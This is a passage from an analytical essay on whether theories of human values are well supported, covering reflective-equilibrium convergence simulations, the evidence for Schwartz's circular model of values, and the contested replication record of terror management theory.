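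Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, used the same model to test convergence. In a small example, the agent starts with three judgments: a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages, a bystander may turn the trolley, and nobody may push the man off the bridge. The agent settles on the principle that one must let five die if saving them requires killing someone, and gives up the judgment about turning the trolley. The man in the earlier example did the opposite. The weaker principle he adopted was not available here, because the pool held only the three judgments, the principle and their negations.

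The main study used 13,000 randomly generated topics, each with seven sentences and two random sets of initial commitments. About 52% of the 26,000 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium, and about 77% of these led to exactly one. Two agents with different commitments on the same topic reached the same equilibrium less often. In 2,444 pairs each agent had exactly one full equilibrium, and in 648 of these, or 27%, the two equilibria were the same. Freivogel considers this respectable, given that the topics and commitments were random, but the 27% excludes the many pairs in which at least one agent had no full equilibrium or several. Of all 13,000 pairs, 5% clearly reached the same equilibrium.

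Freivogel therefore also looked for weaker forms of agreement. Two sets of commitments are compatible if an agent could accept both without contradiction. Among the pairs that reached full equilibrium, only 7% had compatible initial sets, while 31% had compatible final sets. The final sets were also slightly more similar to each other, sentence by sentence. In a further study, he started agents from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments on each of 30 topics. The agents who reached full equilibrium ended in a median of only 22 different sets per topic. This counts against the charge that "anything goes" with this method. But for every sentence in every topic, some agents ended up accepting it and others denying it.

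Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, reached a more pessimistic result with a different model. Their agents meet cases one at a time, as people do with thought experiments. Each case is a string of features, and a principle consists of one central case plus a limit on how far other cases may differ from it. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent may suppress the intuition, shift the central case, change the limit or postpone the case. The rules guarantee that every agent reaches its own equilibrium. With five features there are 128 possible equilibria, not counting the trivial ones that accept or reject everything, so two agents would share one by chance less than 1% of the time.

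Even so, communities of ten agents rarely settled on a single equilibrium. Baumgaertner and Lassiter gave the agents more and more in common, including the same starting principle, intuitions, order of cases and habits for resolving conflicts. This helped, but agents could still diverge, and most of the conditions under which all ten agreed were implausible for real people. The model may exaggerate the problem because agents can never reopen a case once they have classified it, which makes early accidents permanent. Real reflection allows second thoughts, though it also involves far more than five features.

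The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Freivogel's agents see the whole topic at once and share the same arguments and weights, and his more encouraging results concern partial agreement. Neither model lets agents talk to each other, which is how people usually discover that they disagree and start looking for the reason. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that this interaction explains much of the agreement in real communities.

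Greater agreement would not answer Brandt's objection. Freivogel suggests that his agents move closer together because they all favour simple theories with many implications. When he gave this preference (systematicity) more weight, more of the final positions were compatible. But the sentences in his main study were random symbols with no content, so the agents could not have been converging on the truth about them.

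## Schwartz's theory of basic values: wide support and rival structures

Reflective equilibrium works with what a person already believes and needs no observations of anyone else, whereas psychologists usually ask thousands of people what matters to them. Shalom Schwartz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published a theory in 1992 that has perhaps the best credentials of any theory of human values. By April 2012, the three main articles introducing it had more than 8,200 citations in Google Scholar, according to *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2012). *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, lists it as the most common model of values in its field, with 34 articles. If wide support could show that a theory of values is correct, it should show that Schwartz's theory is.

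### Ten values on a circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in a person's life. He based his list on three requirements that all people face: biological needs, coordination with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. The 1992 theory has ten values. In 2012 Schwartz and colleagues divided the same range of goals into nineteen values by splitting the broader ones and adding humility and "face", concern for one's public image.

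| Higher-order group | The ten values | The nineteen values |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Self-direction of thought, self-direction of action, stimulation |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Achievement, power over people, power through resources |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Personal security, societal security, conformity to rules, interpersonal conformity, tradition |
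| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance |
| On the borders between groups | Hedonism | Hedonism, face, humility |

Earlier psychologists had listed values, but Schwartz also set out how they are related, by placing them on a circle according to whether their motives agree or conflict. A single action can often serve two neighbouring values, while values on opposite sides usually conflict. Someone who defies an authority, for example, may satisfy both self-direction and stimulation but acts against conformity. Schwartz compares the circle to a colour wheel, on which red shades into orange without a natural boundary. In 1992 he called his own division of the circle "arbitrary", so he can accept four, ten or nineteen values without contradicting himself.

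The theory describes the dieter's conflict as one between hedonism and whatever value her diet serves. That value might be face if she diets for her appearance, but if she diets for her health, her motive has no settled place on the circle. In 45% of 255 samples, the questionnaire item about health lay far from the other security items, and Schwartz and colleagues thought health might be a separate value whose meaning varies between cultures.

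### From answers to a map

Schwartz's first questionnaire asked people to rate 56 or 57 abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. Adolescents and people with less education had trouble with it, so he replaced the abstract values with short portraits of people. The latest version has 57 sentences, three for each of the nineteen values. Each describes a person by something that matters to them, such as caring for nature. Respondents rate how much that person is like them, from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me").

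Some people give high ratings to everything, so researchers often subtract each respondent's average rating from their scores. A man whose ratings average 5 and who gives tradition a 5 gets an adjusted score of 0 for tradition. A woman whose ratings average 3 and who gives it a 4 gets an adjusted score of 1, because she rates tradition higher relative to her other values, even though her original rating was lower than his.

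Researchers then correlate the scores across people and use multidimensional scaling to turn the correlations into a map, on which values that tend to go together should be close to each other. One rule converts a correlation r into a distance of √(2(1 − r)), so a correlation of 0.5 becomes a distance of 1 and a correlation of −0.5 becomes 1.73. A computer then moves the points around until the distances on a flat map match these distances as closely as possible. A flat map can always fit three points, but it usually can't reproduce the 171 distances between nineteen values, so a good fit for nineteen is informative.

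The usual measure of misfit is stress, the square root of Σ(d − d̂)² / Σd², where d is a distance on the map and d̂ is the distance implied by the correlations. Schwartz and colleagues' map of 48 questionnaire items had a stress of 0.19. By an old rule of thumb from the statistician Joseph Kruskal, 0.2 is poor, but stress rises with the number of points, and this map had many. The researchers then drew boundaries, which could be curved, around each value's items. They counted a value with three items as a distinct region if they could draw a boundary around its items that enclosed no more than one item from another value.

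The scoring method also produces some of the negative correlations between values. Researchers subtract each person's average rating from that person's ratings, so everyone's scores for all k values add up to zero. If the scores are equally variable, their average correlation must then be −1/(k − 1), or about −0.06 for nineteen values, even if every correlation was positive in the raw ratings. But the theory predicts which values end up opposite each other, and the arithmetic does not determine that.

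### Testing the circle

In the 1992 study, Schwartz collected ratings of 56 values in 20 countries, mostly from schoolteachers and students. The ten values appeared as regions in most samples, in roughly the predicted order. He had considered an eleventh, spirituality, but dropped it because it did not appear consistently. Ten values can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, not counting rotations and mirror images, so luck is not a plausible explanation for the result.

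The 2012 study tested the nineteen values on 6,059 people in 15 samples from ten countries. These were convenience samples, including New Zealand students who took part for course credit and the parents of Finnish schoolchildren. Schwartz and colleagues used confirmatory factor analysis, which checks how well the answers fit a model in which each item reflects a particular value. They required a score of at least 0.90 on one common index of fit, but the full model scored 0.87 in the samples that used a six-point scale. After they dropped nine items and moved another to a different value, the index rose to 0.92. In the samples that used an eleven-point scale, it rose from 0.84 to 0.89. They chose the changes and tested the result on the same data, so the improvement is weaker evidence than a good fit to new data would be.

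One prediction about the order of the values failed. Schwartz and colleagues expected universalism to lie next to self-direction, since tolerance and independent thought both require an open mind, and benevolence to lie between universalism and conformity. In all 15 samples, universalism and benevolence swapped places, although tolerance still lay next to self-direction in three of them. Schwartz and colleagues had no definitive explanation, but they suggested that protecting nature, which is part of universalism, had become a social norm and a response to threat, and so had moved towards conformity and security.

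In *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups*, Schwartz and Cieciuch (2021) ran a much larger test, with 53,472 people and 32 language versions of the questionnaire. On a map of the pooled data, all nineteen values lay in the theorised order. However, Schwartz had already revised that order to match the 2012 data, which placed benevolence next to self-direction. The success still counts, because he changed the prediction before researchers collected the new data between 2017 and 2020. When the earlier prediction failed, he kept the circle and changed the order, which is the kind of adjustment Duhem described.

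Schwartz and Cieciuch also compared each group's map with the pooled map. All 49 groups matched it closely on the first dimension and 40 on the second, where Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly failed to match. This comparison shows that the groups resemble one another, since the pooled map combines their own data.

The factor models fitted well for most of the circle but not for self-enhancement, where only 22 groups met all three standards of fit. After the researchers adjusted the model group by group, every group met the main standards. The original model fitted worse in less developed countries, with a correlation of 0.55 between fit and the Human Development Index. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that people living with scarcity make fewer distinctions between kinds of self-interest. Less practice with questionnaires might also explain the poorer fit.

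Two studies add support. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, gave the questionnaire to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60 and found that it measured all nineteen values consistently. Smallenbroek, Leijen and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Schwartz values framework using the Rokeach values survey*, recovered eight of the ten original values, all but power and tradition, from Dutch answers to an older questionnaire by Milton Rokeach. Rokeach did not design his list to test Schwartz's theory, but Schwartz built his first questionnaire on Rokeach's work, so the two are not fully independent.

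Shorter questionnaires have supported Schwartz's structure less clearly. The European Social Survey uses only 21 portraits, and *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* reports that analysts could separate only seven values in its data and had to merge some neighbouring ones. In *Do we have to combine Values in the Schwartz’ Human Values Scale?*, Knoppen and Saris (2009) questioned whether merging made sense and proposed an alternative. Charalampi's *Investigating the Structure of Schwartz’s Values Scale* found reliable scales for openness to change and self-enhancement in the 2010 Greek data but did not confirm the dimensions Schwartz had proposed.

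A defender can reasonably attribute these failures to a questionnaire with about two items per value. But then the successes must also be partly due to the questionnaire's length and wording. Someone who writes three similar items for each of nineteen values, and drops the items that don't group as expected, is likely to find nineteen clusters.

### Why agreement between items is not enough

Questionnaire studies report scale reliability more routinely than any other evidence. In the 49 groups, the nineteen values had an average alpha of 0.70. Humility had the lowest average, 0.47, and reached the researchers' threshold of 0.60 in only four groups. Personal security reached it in 16, achievement in 27 and self-direction of thought in 35. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that humility combines two motives, self-restraint and concern for others, and that researchers may have to accept an unreliable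 scale. The four higher-order sets of values were much more reliable, with an average alpha of 0.84.

The broad groups' higher alphas do not show that they are more unified than humility. The average correlation between items is r = α / (k − (k − 1)α), where α is alpha and k is the number of items. For humility, with three items and an alpha of 0.47, this is 0.47 / 2.06, or 0.23. Conservation, as Schwartz and Cieciuch score it, has 18 items and an alpha of 0.84. Its average correlation is 0.84 / 3.72, which is also 0.23. Conservation's alpha is higher because it has six times as many items.

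Researchers can also raise alpha without any change in people's values by asking more similar questions. Schwartz originally chose varied items to cover all of a broad value, which kept the correlations between them low. The newer questionnaire uses narrower values and more uniform items. When researchers combine its items to score the original ten values, the average alpha is 0.76, compared with 0.64 for the previous 40-item version.

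Even strong correlations do not show that the answers have a single common cause. Suppose a questionnaire measures tradition with three items, and three unrelated causes affect the answers: attachment to family, religious faith and national pride. Each item depends equally on two of these causes: the item about family rituals on attachment and faith, the one about religious customs on faith and pride, and the one about national culture on pride and attachment. Any two items share one of their two causes, so they correlate at 0.5, and Cronbach's alpha is 3 × 0.5 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 0.75. Most psychologists would accept this as a scale for tradition, yet no single cause affects all three items. Godfrey Thomson made a similar point about intelligence tests in 1916.

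Factor analysis does not help much with such a short scale. A model with one underlying value has enough adjustable numbers to reproduce the correlations among three items exactly. *Domains of Everyday Creativity and Personal Values*, a Russian study that used the nineteen scales, notes that the model's fit is therefore perfect by definition. Schwartz and Cieciuch tested several values together, so their models could fail, as the one for self-enhancement did. But passing such a test mainly shows that the items for one value correlate more strongly with each other than with the items for other values, and the invented tradition items would pass it too.

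Psychologists want a test to have construct validity as well as reliability. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that researchers should place an attribute they can't observe directly in a network of laws that link it to other attributes and to observations. A test gains validity as the network's predictions come true. Schwartz's theory does well by this standard. In the 2012 data, tradition scores correlated at 0.59 with how important people said religion was in their lives, while scores for societal security, its neighbour on the circle, correlated at 0.24. Each of the nineteen values differed from its neighbours in its correlations with at least two of 22 other variables.

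Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued in 2004 that this is not enough. They define a test as valid only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The invented tradition scale would predict churchgoing, family visits and flag-waving, which would give it an impressive network, but no single attribute would cause the answers. Schwartz has a partial defence, because he does not need nineteen separate causes. If values form a continuum, a scale can cover part of it without measuring a distinct attribute. But his theory still requires real conflicts between motives, since these are supposed to produce the circle.

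The conflicts are supposed to arise within a person making a decision, but the maps show correlations across people, and the two can differ. Fast typists may make fewer mistakes than slow ones, even though each typist makes more when she speeds up. Similarly, people who rate stimulation highly might tend to rate security low without feeling any conflict. Anat Bardi and colleagues addressed this in 2009 by measuring the same people's values more than once. When a value became more important to someone, its neighbours tended to rise with it and opposing values tended to fall. This makes the theory's explanation considerably more plausible, although the study still relied on questionnaire answers.

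### From scores to behaviour

If people's scores reflect their motives, the scores should also predict behaviour. The 2012 data include one question about the frequency of a behaviour, prayer outside religious services. Frequency of prayer correlated at 0.45 with tradition scores and at 0.13 with conformity to rules. A correlation of 0.45 accounts for about 20% of the variation. If both measures followed a normal distribution, someone above the median on tradition would have about a 65% chance of being above the median in prayer, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

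Praying is a fairly favourable case for linking values to behaviour, because the definition of tradition already mentions religious traditions and respondents reported their own praying. In a set of studies from 2003, Bardi and Schwartz compared people's values with their everyday behaviour, as reported by themselves or by partners and peers. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviour that expresses them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to it, and security, conformity, achievement and benevolence only weakly. Bardi and Schwartz suggested that social pressure explains some of the difference, since most people help their friends whether or not they rate benevolence highly. Situations can also outweigh values, as experiments described later in this report illustrate.

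The figures for opinions are modest too. Schwartz and colleagues tried to predict agreement that it is hard to get ahead in life without lots of money. The ten values explained 14.3% of the variation in answers, and the nineteen explained 16.5%. For opinions on equal rights for homosexual couples, the figures were 13.0% and 15.3%, with gender included. These results are respectable for survey research and show that the scores help predict opinions. But they leave most of the variation unexplained, so another theory could predict equally well.

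### Inglehart and the meaning of age

The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that values depend on the economic conditions people grew up in, and that people give priority to whatever was scarce then. Generations that grew up in prosperity should therefore care less about order and prices than their parents did, and more about free speech and having a say in government. His later work used the World Values Survey and, according to *The development of a glossary of contemporary Chinese values*, placed societies on two dimensions, one from traditional to secular-rational values and the other from survival to self-expression.

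In *Two Theories on the Test Bench*, Datler, Jagodzinski and Schmidt (2013) compared Inglehart's and Schwartz's theories on internal validity, which is how well people's answers fit the structure a theory proposes, and external validity, which is how the theory's values relate to other things. Such a comparison can show which theory organises the answers better or predicts more. It cannot by itself show that the better-performing theory correctly describes the structure of people's motives, since both theories might describe the same answers usefully.

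Schwartz's and Inglehart's theories do conflict on why older people tend to rate tradition and security more highly. In the 2012 Italian sample, age correlated with tradition at 0.26 and with societal security at 0.25. Schwartz and colleagues presume that people become more attached to habits and institutions as they age. On Inglehart's account, older people grew up in harder times and kept the priorities they formed then. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because people of the same age in it were also born at about the same time.

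This is a real case of underdetermination between theories with large literatures, which Turchin and Denkenberger's argument needed but lacked. Further data could help to resolve it. Surveys that follow the same people for decades, or compare 70-year-olds from different generations, can show how much of the difference comes from ageing. Both processes could well be at work.

Another rival, Valdiney Gouveia's functional theory, arranges values by two functions, guiding action and expressing needs, which produces six types instead of a circle. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* compared it with Schwartz's theory. The reliabilities of Gouveia's six types ranged from 0.56 to 0.69, and those of Schwartz's nineteen values from 0.59 to 0.87. Schwartz's scales are better by that standard, though his measure had 57 items and Gouveia's had 18.

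### Starting from the dictionary

Schwartz decided in advance what kinds of values to look for. The lexical approach instead starts from the words of a language. It assumes, as *From Affect to Values* explains, that people are more likely to have words for the characteristics that matter more. Researchers collect value words from dictionaries, ask people to rate them, and look for groups in the ratings. This should reduce the influence of a theorist's expectations on the result.

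In 2016, Boele de Raad and colleagues compared the value vocabularies of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain, using 139 shared items and five components: self-direction, virtue, pleasure, spirituality, and pride and reputation. They had earlier also arranged Dutch and Spanish values in circles, but in a different order from Schwartz's. They criticised his theory for giving too much room to security and too little to aesthetic values, and for imposing a fixed framework that misses what is specific to a culture.

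Schwartz (2017), in *Theory-driven versus lexical approaches to value structures*, rejected most of this. He thought the real puzzle was the absence of security from the lexical results, since people put safety ahead of other aims when they feel even moderately threatened. He had also invited researchers in 20 countries to add values missing from his first questionnaire, and none had mentioned aesthetics. In De Raad and colleagues' own results, the word "aesthetics" fell into a group about comfort, along with consumption and sexuality. The reply about aesthetics is weaker than it looks, because researchers who had agreed to use Schwartz's questionnaire were perhaps not the most likely to find gaps in it.

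Schwartz mainly answered that his critics had mistaken the purpose of the theory. Its only claim is that whatever values a group has will lie on a circle according to how compatible their motives are. It is not meant to list every value or to fix the number or names of the circle's segments. He pointed out that Ingwer Borg and colleagues had found the circle in an Estonian questionnaire built on the lexical approach. He also found traces of it in De Raad and colleagues' results. When they divided the ratings into seven components, six resembled his power, benevolence, tradition, achievement, self-direction and stimulation, and components that split off from the same larger one tended to correspond to values close together on his circle.

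The Estonian result is good evidence because the questionnaire did not come from Schwartz's theory. In his general answer, though, Schwartz allowed that the order continues to evolve, "though only at the margins", and that it depends partly on the choice of items and methods. He added that the values might lie on a sphere, which would look like different circles from different angles. Each point is reasonable given messy data, but together they make it hard to know which lexical result would count against the theory. A clear failure might be a set of values that people rate as compatible in one large group of languages and as opposed in another, with no difference in questionnaires to explain it.

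He also criticised De Raad and colleagues for using principal components analysis, which summarises items without assuming any underlying factors. Their components therefore mixed different things and overlapped. To compare three languages, they had to drop the items the languages didn't share, and so lost most of each country's distinctive vocabulary. Schwartz concluded that they too had imposed a common set of values on their respondents. For five of the 15 values specific to one language, no single shared component captured even half of the variation. His objection is strong, and it applies to any attempt to compare cultures while describing each in its own terms.

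Schwartz then checked the five components against older rankings of the three countries. The countries ranked in the same order on virtue and pleasure as on two of his own cultural dimensions, but the other three components did not match related dimensions by Schwartz, Inglehart or Geert Hofstede. He took this as support for virtue and pleasure only. With three countries, this is hardly evidence either way, since two unrelated rankings of three things have a one in six chance of matching exactly. With five components, the probability of two or more exact matches by chance alone is about one in five.

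He closed by arguing that, because people study values to explain attitudes and behaviour, the lexical researchers should show that their components keep what is specific to a culture while adding to the predictions of existing theories. De Raad, Timmerman and colleagues (2017) answered each of his points in *The Psycho-Lexical Approach in Exploring the Field of Values* and again compared how well the two approaches cover the domain. But a better list of words or better predictions on one side would not mean that the other side's structure is false, unless the two structures imply different things about the same people.

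### Ratings, motives and approval

The evidence for Schwartz's theory establishes a recurring pattern in what people say matters to them. People who rate tradition highly tend to rate stimulation relatively low, and those who care most about others' welfare tend to care less about power. The pattern has appeared in dozens of countries and with several questionnaires, at least one of which was developed independently of the theory, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence or the product of one badly designed survey.

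The cause of the pattern is less certain. Schwartz argues that pursuing one motive gets in the way of pursuing another. But people also understand what the words mean, and they may try to describe themselves consistently. Someone who has just said she resembles a person who loves surprises may hesitate to say she resembles one who avoids all risk. The circle could then partly reflect how people think the descriptions fit together. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to observe people choosing between the values when something is at stake, and compare those conflicts with the ones shown in the circle.

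Many of the rival structures are also more compatible than they seem. If one analyst divides the same circle into seven segments and another into nineteen, they may disagree only about which division is more convenient. This makes Schwartz's theory a weaker example of Turchin and Denkenberger's argument than the number of rival theories suggests. There may also be no correct number of human values to discover, as Schwartz's remark about arbitrary divisions implied.

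Suppose the circle is the structure of human motives, and the dieter fills in a questionnaire that describes someone for whom pleasure is important. She might answer "like me" because she thinks about cake all afternoon, or "not like me" because she doesn't want to be that kind of person. Schwartz describes values as beliefs about desirable goals, which suggests the second answer, but he also says that they can motivate people unconsciously, which suggests the first. We can't tell from her score which way she read the question. Even if we could, she might score high on hedonism and still regard her love of pleasure as a weakness, and the theory provides no way to determine whether she is right.

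## Terror management theory: hundreds of studies and a disputed replication

Terror management theory traces human values partly to the fear of death, whereas Schwartz traces them to the needs of individuals and groups. Three American psychologists, Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, proposed the theory in 1986, drawing on *The Denial of Death* (1973) by the anthropologist Ernest Becker. It is a good test of the third credential because it has a very large literature, but many psychologists now doubt its main experimental finding. A database search for "terror management" returned 2,394 articles, according to *Is Terror Management Theory Immortal?* (2022), a post on the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack's blog, Replication Index.

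### Values as protection from fear

Like other animals, people try to stay alive, but they also know that they will die. According to the theory, this knowledge would terrify them if they had no protection from it. *Are we truly special and unique?* (Rodríguez-Ferreiro, Barberia and colleagues, 2019) describes two kinds of protection. One is faith in a cultural worldview, a shared picture of the world that gives life meaning and promises an escape from death to those who live up to its standards. The escape may be literal, as in heaven, or symbolic, as when a woman expects her children or her country to outlast her. The other protection is self-esteem, a person's conviction that they are living up to those standards.

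People therefore hold to their culture's values partly to reduce their fear of death. The dieter may keep her diet partly because the people around her admire self-control, and meeting their standard makes her feel that she is more than a body that will die. This claim about why people care about their values could be descriptively correct and still leave open which of her motives should count as her values.

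The theory also leads to the mortality salience hypothesis. If values protect people from the fear of death, reminding people of death should make them defend their values more strongly, by being harsher to those who violate them and warmer to those who uphold them. Researchers have looked for this effect in many areas. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues mention experiments in which people who had thought about death gave more hot sauce to someone who disagreed with their worldview, and others in which they reported a stronger desire for children. Chew and Yap (2021) add that reminders of death made people more likely to drive recklessly if driving mattered to their self-esteem.

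### The judges and the standard experiment

Abram Rosenblatt and colleagues published the first tests in 1989. In the best-known one, 22 municipal court judges in Tucson, Arizona, filled in questionnaires supposedly about personality and bail decisions. A randomly chosen half also answered two questions, one about the emotions that the thought of their own death aroused and one about what would happen to them physically when they died. All the judges then read about a woman charged with prostitution and set her bail. Those who had written about death set an average of $455, and the others $50.

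Rosenblatt and colleagues reasoned that prostitution violates conventional morality, which the judges would defend more strongly after thinking about death. In a second experiment, with students, the death questions raised bail only among those who disapproved of prostitution. This result fits the theory better than the idea that thinking about death makes people more punitive in general. But the samples were small. In a group of eleven judges, one judge setting bail $1,000 higher raises the average by about $91.

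Most later experiments follow the same plan, with two changes. The control group usually writes about another unpleasant topic, such as dental pain, so that unpleasantness alone can't explain a difference between the groups. Researchers also usually add a delay, often another questionnaire, before they measure how strongly people defend their worldview. Chew (2023) explains that people at first suppress thoughts of death, then begin to defend their values once those thoughts are outside conscious attention but still easily accessible.

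### How a literature can grow around a false claim

In 2010 Brian Burke, Andy Martens and Erik Faucher combined 277 of these experiments in a meta-analysis. The average correlation between thinking about death and the predicted response was 0.35. This is equivalent to a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations between groups of equal size, which is large for social psychology. Chew reports that 221 of the experiments, or 80%, had positive results. Burke and his co-authors found no sign that selective publication had distorted the average.

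A false claim can also produce a large average effect. Suppose 1,000 teams test such a claim, each using two groups of 28 people. That is about the average group size in research on mortality salience, according to a later review quoted in Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025). At the usual 5% significance level, about 50 teams will find a difference by chance, about 25 of them in the predicted direction. If journals publish only those 25 results, readers will see 25 papers in favour of the claim and none against it.

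The published effects will also look substantial. With 28 people per group, a difference has to be at least 0.54 standard deviations to be significant, so all 25 papers will report an effect of at least that size. Their average will be about 0.64, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31. The figure of 0.35 from Burke and his colleagues is therefore not much higher than what selective publication could produce even if there were no real effect.

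However, selective publication alone is unlikely to explain 221 positive results. If each experiment had a 2.5% chance of a positive result, researchers would have had to run about 8,800 experiments to get that many. Flexible analysis makes the number much smaller. In 2011 Joseph Simmons and two colleagues simulated researchers who could choose between two outcome measures, add participants after a first look at the results, decide whether to control for gender, and drop one of three conditions. Combining all four raised the false-positive rate from 5% to about 61%. If half of those false positives were in the predicted direction, about 730 experiments would be enough. About 500 of these would be unpublished failures, which is a lot for one field but not impossible over two decades. Researchers wouldn't have to be dishonest, since each choice can seem reasonable at the time.

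Selection is likely even if the claim is true. If the real correlation is 0.18, the figure a 2025 review recommends assuming in future studies, an experiment with 28 people per group has about a 27% chance of a significant result. About 75 of 277 such experiments should then produce one, but 221 did.

The data contain more direct signs of selection. Small studies need larger effects to reach significance, so selective publication tends to make the smallest studies report the largest effects. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed the 2010 data, along with a cluster of results just above the threshold for significance. In a model that allows for selective publication, the average correlation fell from 0.35 to 0.22. They noted that such patterns can have innocent causes, and that bias in the literature would not mean the effect is absent.

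### Twenty-one laboratories

Correcting old studies statistically requires guesses about the missing ones. A new study avoids this problem if it reports its result whatever the outcome. *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019) describes the largest attempt to repeat a classic experiment on mortality salience and the defence of values. The experiment was the first study in a 1994 paper by Greenberg and colleagues. It found that Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one than a control group who had written about watching television.

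The project mainly tested whether replications succeed more often when the original researchers help. Klein and colleagues had looked for a finding that was likely to replicate but might depend on informal tips from those researchers. Twenty-one American laboratories took part, with about 2,200 participants. Klein and colleagues randomly assigned about half of the laboratories to design their own version from the published description, without expert advice. The others followed a single procedure that included modifications and informal tips from several of the original researchers.

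Neither version reproduced the effect. *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, by Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues, reports an overall difference of 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). The interval includes zero and is far below the 0.75 implied by the 2010 meta-analysis. Because neither group of laboratories found an effect, the project could not show whether expert advice helps.

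Klein and colleagues acknowledged from the start that the timing of their study was a limitation. The laboratories collected data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors had said that they would not run the study at that time. A heated election could plausibly change how Americans react to essays about America. But if the effect disappears in such conditions, it is less general than one would expect from a theory about a basic human fear.

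### The dispute over exclusions

Armand Chatard, Gilad Hirschberger and Pyszczynski objected in 2020 that Klein and his team had not followed the plan they had registered in advance. According to the critics, the plan required at least 40 participants in each condition, or 80 per laboratory, and several laboratories had fallen short. When the critics kept only laboratories that met this minimum and had followed the advised procedure, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction.

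This is a serious objection, because a plan registered in advance is meant to stop researchers from choosing rules after seeing the data. But the objection matters less for the combined result. Even with 40 people per condition, a laboratory would usually miss an effect of 0.37 standard deviations (equivalent to a correlation of 0.18), so requiring that minimum would not make each laboratory's result reliable. A combined analysis gives small laboratories less weight. Leaving them out discards information, and there is no obvious reason including them would hide a real effect.

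Researchers also reasonably disagreed about which participants to include. The original authors had suggested that the effect might appear only among white participants born in the United States, or only among those who also identified strongly with the country. Hoogeveen and colleagues therefore compared the results under different inclusion rules. They used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

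| Data included | Laboratories | Participants | Estimated effect | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All laboratories, Hoogeveen and colleagues' choice | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 | No effect, by 10.3 to 1 |
| Main analysis of the published replication | 17 | 1,544 | 0.02 | No effect, by 5.4 to 1 |
| Chatard's choice: larger laboratories with the advised procedure | 7 | 699 | 0.08 | No effect, by 2.2 to 1 |
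| The same, white and US-born participants only | 7 | 378 | 0.14 | An effect, by 1.1 to 1 |
| The same, strong American identity also required | 7 | 225 | 0.18 | An effect, by 1.3 to 1 |

The estimates rise as the rules become stricter, as the theory's defenders would expect. But the strictest rule keeps only about a tenth of the participants, and its estimate is so uncertain that the effect could be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.49. The ratios in the last two rows are too close to 1 to be evidence for either side. Hoogeveen and colleagues then analysed 45 different combinations of rules, this time averaging over two versions of the hypothesis that there is an effect. Only two combinations favoured an effect, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and both used less than half the data.

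The critics' analysis therefore does not rule out an effect in a particular group under particular conditions, but it provides little evidence for one. A new study with a large enough sample, limited to Americans who identify strongly with their country, could test this properly.

### Later tests and corrections

Other attempts to repeat the effect have also failed. Rodríguez-Ferreiro and colleagues repeated a study in which people who had thought about death gave a higher rating to an essay that described humans as unlike other animals. The original effect was 1.13 standard deviations, from only 20 participants in the relevant conditions. In the replication, with 128 Spanish students, it was 0.09. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Bjørn Sætrevik and Hallgeir Sjåstad tested national patriotism with 101 Norwegians and then 784 Americans, and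 did not replicate the effect.

The largest recent test examined an earlier step in the theory. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, asked 3,447 students in 22 laboratories to write about death or dental pain, and then measured how readily words about death came to mind. In one task, students completed 25 word fragments, six of which could become words about death ("COFF _ _" could become "coffin" or "coffee"). Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more such words on average, so writing about death does bring it to mind, but only slightly. The effect was stronger without a delay, which contradicts the usual account of why experiments need one.

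Rife and colleagues did not measure the defence of values, so their study does not conflict with the 21 laboratories' result. They suggest that the theory's basic claims could be true even if the usual writing task is too weak to test them. This defence, of the kind Duhem described, saves the theory by dropping the assumption that two written questions are enough to arouse the fear of death. But then the hundreds of experiments that relied on those questions no longer support the theory.

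In *Managing the terror of publication bias*, Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025) applied several methods of correcting for selective publication to between 643 and 825 studies and got conflicting results. They concluded that some of the studies reflect real effects, that most were too small, and that many individual effects may be spurious. They recommended that future replications assume a correlation of 0.18 and follow expert guidance strictly.

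Schimmack reads the same evidence more harshly. He estimates that at most about 43% of the significant results are false positives, but this maximum is uncertain, ranging from 20% to 100%. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out that all of the results are false, but it doesn't show that most are. He makes an exception for 15 results that are too strong to come from chance or flexible analysis, though errors or fraud could have produced them. In Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, he also claims that Chen and colleagues entered some F-values as if they were t-values. In a comparison of two groups, F is the square of t. With 28 people per group, a t of 2.5 means an effect of 0.67 standard deviations, but treating the corresponding F of 6.25 as a t would give 1.67.

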